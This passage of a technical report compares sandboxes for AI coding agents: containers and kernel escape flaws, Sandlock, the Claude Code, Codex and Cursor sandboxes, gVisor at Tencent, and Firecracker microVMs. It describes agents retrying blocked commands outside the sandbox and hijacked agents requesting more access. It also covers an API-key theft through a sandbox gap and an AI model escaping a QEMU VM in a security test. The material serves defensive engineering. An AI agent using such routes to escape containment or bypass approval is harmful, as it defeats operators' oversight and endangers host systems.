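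An attacker can use a kernel flaw to escape a container only if the host's kernel includes the faulty code, the container can reach that code, and the fault gives the attacker some control over memory or files. Cybernews also describes CVE-2026-72018, a flaw that lets an attacker become root but requires permission to administer the network. Docker doesn't give containers this permission by default, so the flaw mainly threatens containers with extra privileges.

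But an attacker needs only one flaw that works, and several came to light in 2026. *The Good, the Bad, and the Container* (Wiederhake, 2026) lists two besides Copy Fail with confirmed container escapes. One of them, GhostLock, had been in the kernel since 2011. The total of 5,976 is therefore a poor measure of the danger, but Depthfirst's concern about slow patching has better support. The Hacker News (2026) reports that kernel developers fixed an escape flaw in packet-filtering code on February 5, and that researchers published working exploits in April and June. Any host that still lacked the update was vulnerable to them.

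Docker agrees that only a kernel update fixes Copy Fail, but argues that the container runtime is often the fastest place to stop an attack. One update to Docker Engine changes the defaults for the whole host and needs no reboot. Docker had its first block ready within two days, but needed five more days to repair its side effects.

Dirty Frag became public one day after Docker released version 29.4.3, before distributions had patches, because someone had broken the agreement to keep it secret. Its flaws were in the modules for encrypted network traffic and for a network protocol called RxRPC, so a rule against AF_ALG sockets did not stop them. An emergency rule of this kind blocks one known route into the kernel, and each new flaw needs another rule.

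Restrictions already in place worked better. According to AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026), an attacker could reach the faulty code either with suitable socket permissions or by creating a new user namespace. Code inside a new user namespace can gain powers over its own private network, which let it reach parts of the kernel it could not use before. Preventing a container from creating user namespaces closes that route, even if nobody knows about the flaw yet.

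AWS suggested setting the number of user namespaces allowed on a host to zero until the operator could install a patch. This conflicts with the advice to use rootless containers, which need a user namespace to start. The setting would disable them and remove the protection they gave against Copy Fail. A less drastic policy is to let the container runtime create a user namespace but forbid the code inside the container from creating another. AWS's other suggestion, to disable the affected modules, also leaves rootless containers working.

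Fragnesia, a third related flaw, became public in mid-May and affected another module for encrypted traffic. AWS's *"Fragnesia" Local Privilege Escalation report* (2026) found that Amazon Linux was not vulnerable because it does not include the module. Only some systems therefore needed an urgent update.

Red Hat tried a Fragnesia exploit on an OpenShift cluster with a vulnerable kernel. In a standard container, the exploit failed because it could not create a user namespace. It failed again when the tester ran the container as root. In a privileged configuration with no seccomp filter, the exploit could create the namespace, but SELinux stopped it from setting up the user accounts inside the namespace, so it could not gain the network privileges it needed.

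The result supports strict defaults, but it comes from one exploit on one cluster, and the tester works in technical marketing for Red Hat, which sells OpenShift. Other Kubernetes systems may have weaker settings. Averlon claims that a container with standard security settings can attack the node through Copy Fail or Dirty Frag, which is plausible if those settings lack a policy like Red Hat's.

Some kernel features are too useful to block. Depthfirst's strongest evidence for this is CVE-2026-80521, a flaw it investigated in the code for Unix sockets. Programs on the same machine, including many databases and test suites, use these sockets to communicate. A runtime could block AF_ALG sockets because hardly any program needs them, but blocking Unix sockets would break ordinary builds. OSV's *CVE-2026-80521* (2026) dates the flaw's public record to August 26. Four weeks later, The Hacker News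 reported that an available exploit could escape a container and gain root on the host, and that Ubuntu had not yet patched the flaw.

Gravi (2026), in *Containers Are a Security Boundary (some assembly required)*, accepts that a kernel exploit can cross between containers but not between virtual machines, but objects that people who dismiss containers rarely say what they are comparing them with. A well-configured container is a clear improvement for a developer whose agent would otherwise run directly on a laptop. It protects the developer's other files from a mistaken delete command, and malware that simply searches for passwords will not find those stored outside the container. A company that runs code for many customers has a harder problem, because any customer may be an attacker with time to prepare an exploit. Until Daytona patched its hosts, they were exposed to such attackers, even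 though no one had misconfigured a container.

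## Sandlock and other sandboxes that filter access to the host kernel

Running an agent in a container requires an image with the project's compiler, libraries and test tools, even though the developer's computer already has them. The developer can instead run the agent's commands directly on that computer and have the operating system limit what they can do. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source tool that does this on Linux. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes the tool.

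Agents may run dozens of short commands a minute, so users notice if each one takes a few hundred milliseconds to start. Wang and Zheng also wanted a tool that works without root privileges, which developers often can't use freely. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) says the makers of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, decided against both containers and virtual machines on the Mac. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

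### Fixed rules and a supervisor

Sandlock's policies contain some rules that are settled before a command starts and others that depend on what the command does.

The kernel enforces the fixed rules. Landlock limits which directories the command can read or write, which TCP ports it can connect to, and whether it can send signals to processes outside the sandbox. A seccomp filter blocks dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. Neither requires root, because a process can use them only to give up access. Child processes inherit the restrictions, so a compiler has the same limits as the build script that started it.

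Other decisions depend on details that the kernel's fixed rules can't check, such as which server a program is trying to reach. The program puts the server's address in memory, where a seccomp filter can't read it. (Docker had the same problem with `socketcall`.) Sandlock therefore has the kernel pause the call and notify a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox, which can read the address. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself on the program's behalf. If it only approved the call, the kernel would read the address again, and another thread in the sandbox could have changed it by then. The supervisor refuses any request it can't check safely.

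The supervisor can also tighten the policy while a job is running. Installing dependencies usually requires the network, but running the tests may not, so Sandlock can withdraw network access when the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on program names to stop an attack, because hostile code can rename a tool. Sandlock can hold back a command's file changes until the developer decides whether to keep them. It also limits memory and the number of processes, but Wang and Zheng consider cgroups stronger against code that tries to exhaust the machine's resources.

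Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later. On an older kernel it refuses to run, since it could only offer weaker protection.

### What the tests measured

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on one computer with a six-core AMD processor and 8 GB of memory. To measure start-up time, they ran `/bin/echo`, which only prints text, and took the median of 20 runs after a warm-up. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds. Docker's total time was about 44 times Sandlock's, but that included creating a container for the command. An operator who keeps one container open for a whole session avoids most of that delay.

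In another test, 50 clients sent 100,000 requests to Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. The median of five runs was 75,200 writes per second with Sandlock and 75,500 without it. Reads were slightly faster with Sandlock, at 74,200 per second against 73,900, so the differences are within normal variation. Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed.

Redis is a favorable test for Sandlock because almost none of its work goes through the supervisor. In another test, the supervisor handled every network message, and the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. An extra 35 microseconds hardly matters for a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. But a large build can open thousands of files, and when Sandlock holds back file changes in its default way, the supervisor also handles each time a file is opened. The published measurements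 don't show how much this slows a build.

Sandlock's security evaluation consisted of ten checks, all of which had the expected result. Sandlock blocked reads, writes and connections that the policy didn't allow, and permitted those it did. One part of a job could read a private directory while another part could not. Sandlock also enforced its limits on processes and memory. These results show that the rules work in simple cases, but none of the checks attacked the kernel or tried to trick the supervisor.

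Python, make, Node.js and the test tool pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories. Wang and Zheng did not report testing Rust and left a broader study of compatibility for later.

### The sandboxes in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Three widely used coding agents have similar sandboxes built in.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes, in the recommended mode |
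| Linux mechanism | bubblewrap, optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp | Landlock and seccomp, with bubblewrap as a fallback |
| macOS mechanism | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Where commands can write | Project and a temporary directory | Project and temporary directories | Project and temporary directories |
| Network | Only sites the user approves | Off | Common package and code sites |
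| After a refusal | Agent may retry outside the sandbox, usually with approval | Codex asks for approval | Agent may retry outside the sandbox after a review |

Bubblewrap is a small program that uses namespaces to give a command a restricted view of files and the network, without needing root. Seatbelt, part of macOS, checks a process and all its children against a written profile. Apple deprecated it in 2016, but Haugland notes that Chrome and other important programs still use it.

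The defaults restrict writing more than reading. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files with credentials, unless the user blocks them. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a similar default, although a version from October 2026 added an option to limit reading to the project. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, the developer's SSH key directory is always readable under the default setting. Cursor also permits access to github.com by default, so malicious code could read a key and upload it to an attacker's GitHub account. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com can enable this kind of theft.

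All three products protect Git hooks, which could otherwise run an attacker's code outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex makes the whole .git directory read-only, so even a commit needs approval. Users can reduce approval requests by making more directories writable. OpenAI adds a general development directory for its own use of Codex, but this lets one project's tests change another project's files.

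When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to run it again without the sandbox. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user has to approve this, but in the mode that skips permission checks, the command runs without approval. A rule that allows a command such as `curl` also approves running it outside the sandbox. Users can turn off these retries with a "strict" setting. They also need to change a second setting, because by default Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start.

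Codex sends requests for more access to the user or, if the user prefers, to a separate reviewer agent. Cursor's recommended mode uses an AI classifier, which Cursor says can make mistakes. Haugland reports that Cursor's agent at first kept repeating blocked commands. Cursor solved this by telling the agent which restriction had blocked the command and sometimes recommending that it ask for more access. These messages make the sandbox easier to use, but a hijacked agent can also ask for more access. The sandbox then protects the user only if the person or model reviewing the request notices that something is wrong.

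Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's own file tools or the external tool servers it uses. Microsoft researchers stole an API key through this gap. Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container or its separate sandbox runtime so that one boundary covers everything.

### A policy for a Rust project

Cargo, Rust's build tool, downloads a project's dependencies, compiles them and runs the tests. Dependencies can contain build scripts, which Cargo runs before compiling, and procedural macros, which run inside the compiler. Both can execute arbitrary code. Cargo can download all the dependencies without running their build scripts, so a policy can allow network access for the download and remove it before the build.

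| | Downloading dependencies | Building and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Read | System libraries, Rust tools, project | The same |
| Write | Private Cargo directory, Cargo.lock | Private Cargo directory, build output, temporary directory |
| Network | index.crates.io and static.crates.io | Only servers that the tests start |
| System calls | Files, memory, processes, threads, ordinary sockets | The same |

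The Rust tools are usually in ~/.rustup and ~/.cargo/bin. The policy hides the rest of the home directory, including SSH keys and the file where Cargo may keep a token for publishing packages. The download also needs a sandbox, because a repository's Cargo settings can specify programs for Cargo to run.

The seccomp filter can block unusual sockets, such as AF_ALG, and calls that mount file systems, load kernel modules, inspect other processes or create user namespaces. A 64-bit Rust build doesn't need `socketcall`, so the filter can block it completely without the compatibility problems that Docker had. The process-creation call `clone3` is harder to filter because it passes its options in memory. The filter can make `clone3` fail as if it didn't exist, and programs that use the standard C library then fall back to the older `clone`, whose options the filter can check.

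OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature of Codex that can express most of the file and network rules. For example, a profile can allow commands to read only the system files that common tools need, and deny access to files that contain passwords.

Under the Rust policy, several ordinary steps would fail:

- **A project may require a different version of Rust.** The version manager, rustup, then tries to download it from static.rust-lang.org and save it in ~/.rustup. If the developer makes that directory writable, malicious code can replace the compiler that the developer later uses outside the sandbox. It is safer for the developer to install the new version first.
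- **Some build scripts download a prebuilt library.** If the library is on GitHub, allowing access to the site also lets any other build script send data there. Sandlock can limit requests to a particular address and method, but for encrypted connections the build has to trust a special certificate so that Sandlock can read the requests.
- **Snapshot tests save their expected results next to the source code.** Making the source directory writable fixes this, but a dependency can then change code that the developer will run later. The developer can instead let the tests work on a copy.
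- **Database tests may need Docker or a database on the host.** Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and on Linux a sandboxed command can't connect directly to a server on the host. Anthropic suggests running such commands outside the sandbox, where they have all the user's permissions.

Blocking processes from inspecting each other also stops debuggers and some test-coverage tools from working, but allowing it exposes more kernel code to every dependency.

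A private Cargo directory means downloading packages again for each project. Cursor can share build caches between sandboxed and ordinary commands to avoid this, but the option is off by default and carries the same risk as a shared pip cache.

### Permitted calls still reach the host kernel

Landlock checks whether a test may open a file, but the host kernel still opens it. As in a container, a test can still reach a flaw in the kernel code that handles any permitted call, and an attacker who gains control of the kernel can take over the developer's computer.

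The Rust policy would have stopped Copy Fail by blocking AF_ALG sockets, but it would not stop exploits of the later flaw in the Unix socket code. Claude Code's optional filter can block Unix sockets, but this breaks tests that use them.

Setting up a sandbox can also expose more of the kernel. Bubblewrap needs to create user namespaces, which Ubuntu 24.04 restricts. Anthropic and OpenAI's *Sandbox* both recommend an AppArmor profile that makes an exception for bubblewrap. If that fails, OpenAI suggests turning off the restriction for the whole machine. Any program could then create a user namespace, which was one way to reach the Dirty Frag flaws. Sandlock avoids this problem because it doesn't require namespaces.

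Wang and Zheng say Sandlock is not meant to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws, and they recommend microVMs for services that run code from many untrusted customers. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Willison reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that the company uses gVisor for the hosted Claude.ai service and a lighter sandbox for Claude Code on a user's computer.

The argument for the lighter sandbox is that developers will use it. Haugland argues that people who have to approve every command soon stop reading the requests. Cursor found that sandboxed agents stopped for approval 40% less often, and by February 2026 a third of requests on supported systems used the sandbox. These are the company's own figures, and they measure convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox prevented. Still, a sandbox with strict file rules guards against accidents and simple malware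 much as a container does, and Sandlock adds only a few milliseconds per command.

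## gVisor at Tencent: builds and tests on a kernel in user space

Sandlock decides which system calls a program may make, but the host kernel still carries out the permitted ones. gVisor carries out the calls itself. It is a user-space kernel, meaning that it acts as a Linux kernel for the code in the sandbox but runs on the host as an ordinary program. Google released it as open source in 2018 and is now donating it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also runs Kubernetes. In *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*, Perot and Chen (2026) list OpenAI and Anthropic among gVisor's users.

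The Chinese technology company Tencent also uses gVisor, to train coding agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task in a real repository and gets a reward based on the results of the project's tests. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for this. If a test fails only because gVisor behaves differently from Linux, the training penalizes a correct fix, so Tencent's engineers compared gVisor with an ordinary container on tens of thousands of coding tasks.

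### One file read and one network send

When a test in an ordinary container opens a file, reads it and sends the contents to a server, the host kernel handles the system calls for all three steps.

gVisor intercepts them. By default it does this with seccomp, which Docker and Sandlock use to refuse dangerous calls. gVisor instead uses seccomp to stop each call before the host kernel acts on it and to pass it to the Sentry, the part of gVisor that does a kernel's work. The Sentry has its own code for processes, memory, files and networking, and its own list of the processes in the sandbox. When the test asks for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in this list without calling the host kernel at all. gVisor can also intercept calls with KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, if the host supports virtualization.

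A second process, the Gofer, has slightly more privileges than the Sentry and manages the container's files. By default, the Sentry can open these files itself, in a mode called directfs. If the operator turns directfs off, the Gofer opens the data file at the Sentry's request and passes back a file descriptor, a handle to the open file. This setting is stricter because an attacker who takes over the Sentry cannot open host files directly. In either mode, when the test reads the file, the Sentry makes its own read call to the host and gives the data to the test. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the test cannot choose the exact arguments of the host call.

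When the test sends data over the network, the Sentry's own network code divides the data into packets and writes them to a virtual Ethernet device. The host kernel forwards the packets, so its packet-handling code remains part of the attack surface. But neither the test nor the Sentry can create a socket on the host, which puts a lot of other kernel code out of reach. The operator can turn on "host networking" for speed, but this exposes the host's network code to the sandbox again.

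The remaining host calls mostly deal with timers, signals, waiting, and files already open. In an early post, gVisor's developers counted 237 Linux system calls that the Sentry could handle and at most 68 that it could make to the host, 15 of them only for networking. The numbers have changed since then, but the restriction works the same way. If the Sentry makes a call not on its allowed list, the host kernel kills the sandbox.

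This design also blocks the known route to Copy Fail without a rule written for it in advance, because code in the sandbox cannot open an AF_ALG socket on the host. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) describes an earlier flaw, in Linux's code for raw network packets, that could let an attacker escape from a container. Docker gave containers the permission this attack required by default so that tools such as `ping` would work. The attack also needed an unusual packet feature that gVisor did not implement, so gVisor needed no specific rule to block it either.

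### What an attacker has to break

An attacker who finds a flaw in the Sentry can take control of it, but the Sentry runs in a sandbox with its own namespaces, almost no capabilities and a strict seccomp filter. To reach the host, the attacker would normally also need a flaw in the host kernel that can be triggered by the system calls that the filter allows. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, the Sentry and the host kernel share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to work against both.

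gVisor's developers also chose the programming language Go because it prevents many memory errors that are common in C, the main language of the Linux kernel. Their early post said this eliminated entire classes of flaws, including "use-after-free", where a program keeps using memory it has already released. This was too optimistic. In October 2026, stack.watch's *Google Gvisor*, a list of published vulnerabilities, added a use-after-free flaw in the Sentry's file system code (CVE-2026-95702). An attacker with ordinary container privileges could run code in the Sentry. The host's seccomp filter and namespaces still confined that code, so the second layer did its job. Release 20260831.0 fixed the flaw.

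A flaw in the Gofer was more serious (CVE-2026-96812). The Gofer wrongly let a container image give the sandbox access to CUSE, a Linux feature that allows ordinary programs to act as hardware devices. An attacker could use that access to run code as root on the host. To do so, the attacker had to deploy a container image on a host with CUSE enabled. An agent can deploy the image for the attacker if it starts images that a stranger's repository specifies. The developers have fixed the flaw, but it shows that an attacker doesn't always have to defeat two kernels, since this attack bypassed the Sentry's restrictions by going through the Gofer.

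Earlier flaws also involved files. In 2018 the Sentry's filter permitted a system call that could rename files on the host. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025), runsc, the program that starts gVisor sandboxes, briefly ran with root-like permissions, which let unprivileged users access restricted files.

stack.watch lists only nine gVisor vulnerabilities since 2018, but this number is not comparable with the thousands published for Linux. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* explains that the project generally gives CVE numbers only to flaws that cross the sandbox boundary. gVisor has far fewer users looking for flaws, too.

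gVisor does not protect against several of the dangers from earlier cases. If the operator mounts a host directory, code in the sandbox can use it, and the project considers this intended behavior. If the operator provides the host's Docker socket, the code can start a container that does not use gVisor. A flaw in containerd, the software that manages containers on many hosts, could have the same result. gVisor relies on cgroups to stop a runaway test from exhausting the machine, and on the operator's network rules to stop stolen data from leaving. It does not generally protect against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from the processor's behavior.

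gVisor also does not isolate data in a sandbox from programs running in the same sandbox, so a malicious dependency can steal any secret the operator has given the agent. For this reason, gVisor's developers recommend a separate sandbox for each customer.

### Tencent's 74,379 comparisons

In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) compared gVisor with runc on ten datasets of coding tasks. Each task comes with a software environment and tests. They ran 74,379 tasks under both runtimes and recorded how many passed. They then fixed problems they had found in gVisor and recalculated the pass rate. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

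| Dataset | Tasks | runc | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100.00% | 99.60% | 100.00% |
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
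| All ten datasets | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

Before the fixes, gVisor's pass rate was 1.6 percentage points below runc's, and afterwards it was 0.13 points above. Tan and colleagues conclude that replacing runc with gVisor barely reduces correctness. They also point out that about 13% of the tasks failed even under runc, because of unreliable tests, incomplete environments or faulty datasets. Someone who tested only gVisor might have blamed it for these failures.

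The total can obscure differences in the smaller task sets because it largely reflects SWE-smith and SWE-rebench, which supply about 80% of the tasks. On terminal-bench2, a set of terminal tasks for agents, two of the 89 tasks still failed under gVisor after the fixes, although all of them passed under runc. On Multi-SWE-RL, the remaining gap of 0.92 points amounts to about 65 tasks.

gVisor offset these losses with gains elsewhere. It passed about 94 more SWE-rebench tasks than runc, which accounts for nearly all of its lead in the total. gVisor is unlikely to be more compatible with Linux software than Linux itself, so these extra passes probably come from tests whose results vary between runs. Tan and colleagues repeated runs on their main datasets to reduce this effect, but they don't publish how many tasks passed only under runc or only under gVisor. Those counts would show the remaining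 incompatibilities more clearly than the difference between two totals.

A small gap between runc and gVisor can be poor evidence of compatibility. Almost three quarters of Multi-SWE-RL's tasks failed under runc, mainly because Tencent was still adapting its test system to the dataset. A task that fails under both runtimes doesn't show whether gVisor would have handled it correctly.

The tasks are also not independent. Before the fixes, many failures came from a few repositories, including the Python library Trio and the file-synchronization program Syncthing, and one repair to gVisor could make hundreds of tasks pass. An operator whose projects use other parts of Linux may find problems that Tencent did not. Small gaps also matter at Tencent's scale, where the difference of 0.06 percentage points on SWE-smith would mean about 600 extra failures per million runs.

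Tan, Liu and Chen use gVisor and wrote about their work on the project's own blog, so they had some reason to present it favorably. However, they report failures in detail, and their fixes are public. They tested whether normal programs work in gVisor, but not whether hostile programs can escape it.

### Why builds and tests failed

Tencent used AI agents to investigate thousands of tasks that behaved differently under the two runtimes. The agents read the logs and source code to propose causes, which engineers then reviewed. The team studied more than 100 cases closely. Some were caused by faults in gVisor, but many were caused by timing, the environment or the tests themselves.

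**A missing system call** caused 16 parts of one Syncthing test to fail. The test used `copy_file_range`, which copies data from one file to another within the kernel. gVisor lacked this call and returned an error. The test also showed that gVisor did not notify programs when another program emptied a file they were watching. Tencent added the call and the notification, and the test passed.

Programs also expect certain files in /proc and in /sys, a similar directory. Some Python libraries read one of these files to find the maximum size of a pipe, a channel between two processes. If the file is missing, the library may stop with an error or behave differently. Missing files are easy to add once someone notices the problem, but testing only system calls would not reveal it.

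**An implemented system call can behave incorrectly.** A program calls `poll` with a list of connections and the events to wait for on each, and Linux writes the results in a separate field. gVisor also changed the list of requested events. As a result, libevent, a library that many programs use to manage connections, could not remove closed connections from its list. The terminal program tmux then checked them repeatedly, using 96.6% of a processor core in each container, compared with almost nothing under runc. The engineers noticed because their cluster was unusually busy. A fault like this can waste a lot of computing power without lowering test pass rates.

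**Slower system calls can make an existing race more likely.** A race is a fault that depends on which of several operations finishes first. In a test of the Thunderbird email app for Android, the build tool Gradle deleted old files while it ran tests. One part of the build sometimes tried to delete a directory while another was still writing to it. Tencent first saw this failure under gVisor, but the same command also failed in five of seven runs under runc. Tan and colleagues say gVisor's slower system calls made the race more likely, but they give no failure rate for gVisor, so the size of the effect is unclear. Running the deletion and the tests as separate commands solved the problem.

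Some differences had nothing to do with gVisor. A test in Jekyll, a website generator, failed under gVisor and passed under runc. That comparison alone would have suggested that gVisor was the cause, but the test failed about a third of the time wherever it ran. The test framework ran tests in random order, and this one passed only if another test had already loaded a plugin.

Tencent's advice for different build tools reflects this mixture of causes:

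| Build tool | Common problem | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gradle | Deleting old files and testing at the same time | Use separate steps |
| CMake | Files change between a check and a copy | Run fewer jobs in parallel |
| sbt, for Scala | Slow start, deep call stacks, unreliable tests | Allow a larger stack and more time for the first build |
| Maven | Downloads time out or the server refuses them | Download packages beforehand |
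| pip and pytest | The visible number of processors may not match the sandbox's quota | Check how many processes the tests start |
| Cargo, npm and Yarn | Few problems | Usually no changes |

Snowflake, a data company, runs its customers' Python, Java and Scala code. Its old sandbox allowed only approved system calls, so engineers had to keep deciding whether to approve the calls that new packages needed, and some of those calls were too dangerous to allow. gVisor solved this problem because the Sentry can handle a dangerous call without passing it to the host.

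But the move exposed two other faults, according to Snowflake's *Rebuilding Snowpark's Execution Sandbox with gVisor* (2026). By default, Linux allows each process 65,530 separate areas of memory. A typical memory-intensive Python job had used a few hundred, but under gVisor it used more than 500 times as many and crashed. A fault in the code that loads programs into memory also crashed some Python packages. Snowflake fixed both faults, neither of which is among Tencent's published examples.

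gVisor's coverage of Linux continues to grow. Tencent has contributed more than ten fixes, and in September 2026 gVisor gained support for systemd, the program that starts and manages background services on most Linux systems. gVisor also has a replacement for the `bwrap` command of bubblewrap, which Claude Code and Codex use for their Linux sandboxes. That could eventually give developers a second kernel on their own computers without a virtual machine.

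### How much slower builds become

Every intercepted call takes extra time. Code that only calculates makes few calls and runs at nearly full speed, but a compiler opens many source files and headers, and installing packages creates thousands of small files. Modal (2025), a cloud company that uses gVisor, reports that loading the machine-learning library PyTorch in Python takes about 26,000 system calls. If each call took two microseconds longer, loading would take about 50 milliseconds more. Opening a file can add much more than two microseconds if directfs is off and the Sentry has to go through the Gofer.

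Tencent's study does not report how long its builds took under either runtime. Perot and Chen, who work on gVisor, acknowledge that its standard version slows some jobs with heavy file or network use, but they don't say by how much. Google, Modal and the Chinese company Ant Group use changes to the Linux kernel that make gVisor considerably faster, so an operator with an ordinary kernel should not expect the same speed. The kernel's maintainers have declined to include these changes because gVisor belonged entirely to Google. Perot and Chen hope the donation will change this.

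Storage tests can also be misleading. Junior (2026), in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, measured file access with fio and found gVisor five to six times faster than runc, which contradicted gVisor's published results. Junior suspected an optimization in how gVisor stores changes to the container's files. gVisor handles system calls in place of the host kernel, which is unlikely to make the same work that much faster, so the two runtimes may have been writing to different kinds of storage. Operators would learn more from timing one of their own builds under both runtimes, with the source code and package cache stored where the agents will use them.

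### Restoring a prepared sandbox

gVisor's checkpoint feature saves every process, open file and network connection in a sandbox, and the contents of its memory. To avoid repeating slow preparation, an operator can install a project's dependencies once, save the sandbox and restore many copies for different agents. A process that loaded PyTorch before the save does not have to load it again after the restore.

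In tests published on November 12, 2026, gVisor's engineers cut the time to restore a sandbox with 2 GiB of memory from 5,106 to 939 milliseconds when reading from a slow disk. When the saved files were already in the host's page cache, the time fell from 651 to 71 milliseconds. The disk's speed limited the 939-millisecond result, so better software could hardly improve it further.

Earlier, in April, Ranjan (2026) announced in *Changing runsc checkpoint compression default* that gVisor would no longer compress saved sandboxes by default. Compression had hardly reduced their size in some tests, and removing it also helps by letting gVisor restore the Sentry's own state and the programs' memory at the same time.

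These times don't include moving the files to another machine. At Vercel, which saves and restores microVMs, downloading a saved microVM could take from several seconds to tens of seconds before the company split the download into parallel parts. The 71-millisecond restore is possible only on hosts that already have the saved sandbox in memory.

A saved sandbox also preserves the effects of everything that ran while it was being prepared. If a malicious dependency ran during installation, every restored copy contains its changes and any process it left running. Each copy also includes any secrets that were in memory when the sandbox was saved. The operator should save the sandbox before giving it any credentials, and prepare and save a new one if a dependency turns out to be malicious.

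### Tencent's case against microVMs

Tan and colleagues prefer gVisor to microVMs partly because, they say, microVMs "must run on bare-metal hosts", which are physical machines rather than virtual ones. gVisor also runs inside ordinary cloud virtual machines, which Tencent says is much cheaper.

The word "must" is too strong, because one virtual machine can run inside another if the cloud company permits nested virtualization. But nesting has its own risks. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes Januscape, a flaw in an old part of KVM that nested virtual machines use but most others don't. It let an attacker escape to the host, and a patch is available. Physical machines avoid nesting, and Vercel uses them for its microVM sandboxes, according to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*. Tencent's practical argument therefore holds for an operator who rents ordinary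 virtual machines, especially where nesting is unavailable.

Tencent also says gVisor starts faster and uses fewer resources, but gives no measurements. It may use less memory because a gVisor sandbox does not start a full Linux kernel and can return memory to the host while it runs. A virtual machine often reserves its memory in advance and keeps its own copies of file data. Those copies can speed up repeated file reads, though, so builds may run more slowly in gVisor.

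In *gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE*, published by Google, Kim and Moritz (2026) report starting 100,000 gVisor sandboxes in 17.3 seconds. They used thousands of machines, so each one started no more than about three sandboxes a second. The result shows that gVisor works on a very large scale, but not that a microVM would have been slower.

Tencent also chose gVisor because it works with Docker and Kubernetes and doesn't require the company to maintain a separate guest kernel. But Tencent had to find and fix places where gVisor behaved differently from Linux, including `poll` and `copy_file_range`, which would have worked from the start in a microVM with a normal Linux guest. The fixes were worthwhile for a company with Tencent's engineers, and other gVisor users now benefit from them. A smaller company with unusual build tools might spend less time maintaining a guest kernel than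 fixing gVisor. Tencent also considers gVisor better suited to GPUs, but its study covers only CPUs.

Opinions differ even within the gVisor project on whether it is as secure as virtual machines. Perot and Chen claim that gVisor's security record is equivalent to that of virtual machines, while gVisor's introduction for researchers calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation". The record is not enough to decide between these views, because both designs had serious escapes in 2026 and they have not received the same amount of scrutiny.

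Kata Containers, which runs containers in small virtual machines, also uses a helper on the host to share files with the sandbox. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026), a flaw in one version of this file-sharing system let an attacker with root in the guest become root on the host, much as gVisor's Gofer flaw did. Kata fixed it in version 3.31.0. With either design, the operator has to update the file-sharing helper as carefully as the kernel.

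## Firecracker, the Vercel challenge and PwnEscape

Tencent had to repair gVisor wherever it behaved differently from Linux. A microVM avoids that work because each sandbox runs an actual Linux kernel inside a small virtual machine. Firecracker is a widely used program for running microVMs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed it for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs, and released it as open source in 2018. Vercel, a cloud company, uses Firecracker for sandboxes that run agents' code. In August 2026, Vercel offered up to $1 million to researchers who could break out of them, and one found a flaw in the host kernel that exposed the host's memory.

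### Two kernels on one processor

Modern processors have a guest mode, in which a virtual machine's kernel runs directly on the processor at nearly full speed. When the kernel tries something that only the host may do, such as using a device, the processor triggers an exit, which stops the guest and returns control to the host.

The processor also keeps the guest's memory separate. The guest kernel decides which memory each of its programs can use, but the processor translates the guest's addresses a second time, using tables that the host controls. These tables map only the memory that the host has assigned to this guest, so even an attacker who controls the guest kernel cannot address another sandbox's memory.

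KVM is the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. It fills in these tables, puts the processor into guest mode and handles exits. It leaves most devices to an ordinary host program called a virtual machine monitor. Firecracker is one such program, and each microVM has its own Firecracker process.

QEMU, an older monitor, can imitate many kinds of PC hardware, including displays. Firecracker offers little more than a disk, a network card and a serial port for text, which is enough to build and test most software. Having fewer devices leaves less code for an attacker to exploit. In August 2026, an AI model escaped from a QEMU virtual machine in a test by a security firm but only managed to crash the host when it attacked Firecracker, according to Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*.

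A flaw in one of the remaining devices could still let a guest take over its Firecracker process. Firecracker comes with a second program, the jailer, to limit the damage. The jailer creates a directory with only the files this microVM needs, places Firecracker in its own namespaces, and switches from root to an unprivileged account. A seccomp filter restricts the calls Firecracker can make to the host kernel. Containers use the same features, but here they confine Firecracker, and the agent's code runs inside the microVM. An attacker who takes over a jailed Firecracker process normally needs another flaw to control the host. Firecracker also runs without the jailer, so the operator has to make sure to use it.

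### A file read and a network packet

When a test in a microVM reads a file, it makes a system call, and the processor enters the guest kernel without leaving guest mode. The guest kernel checks the test's permissions and looks for the file in its own page cache. If the contents are there, it returns them without involving the host kernel.

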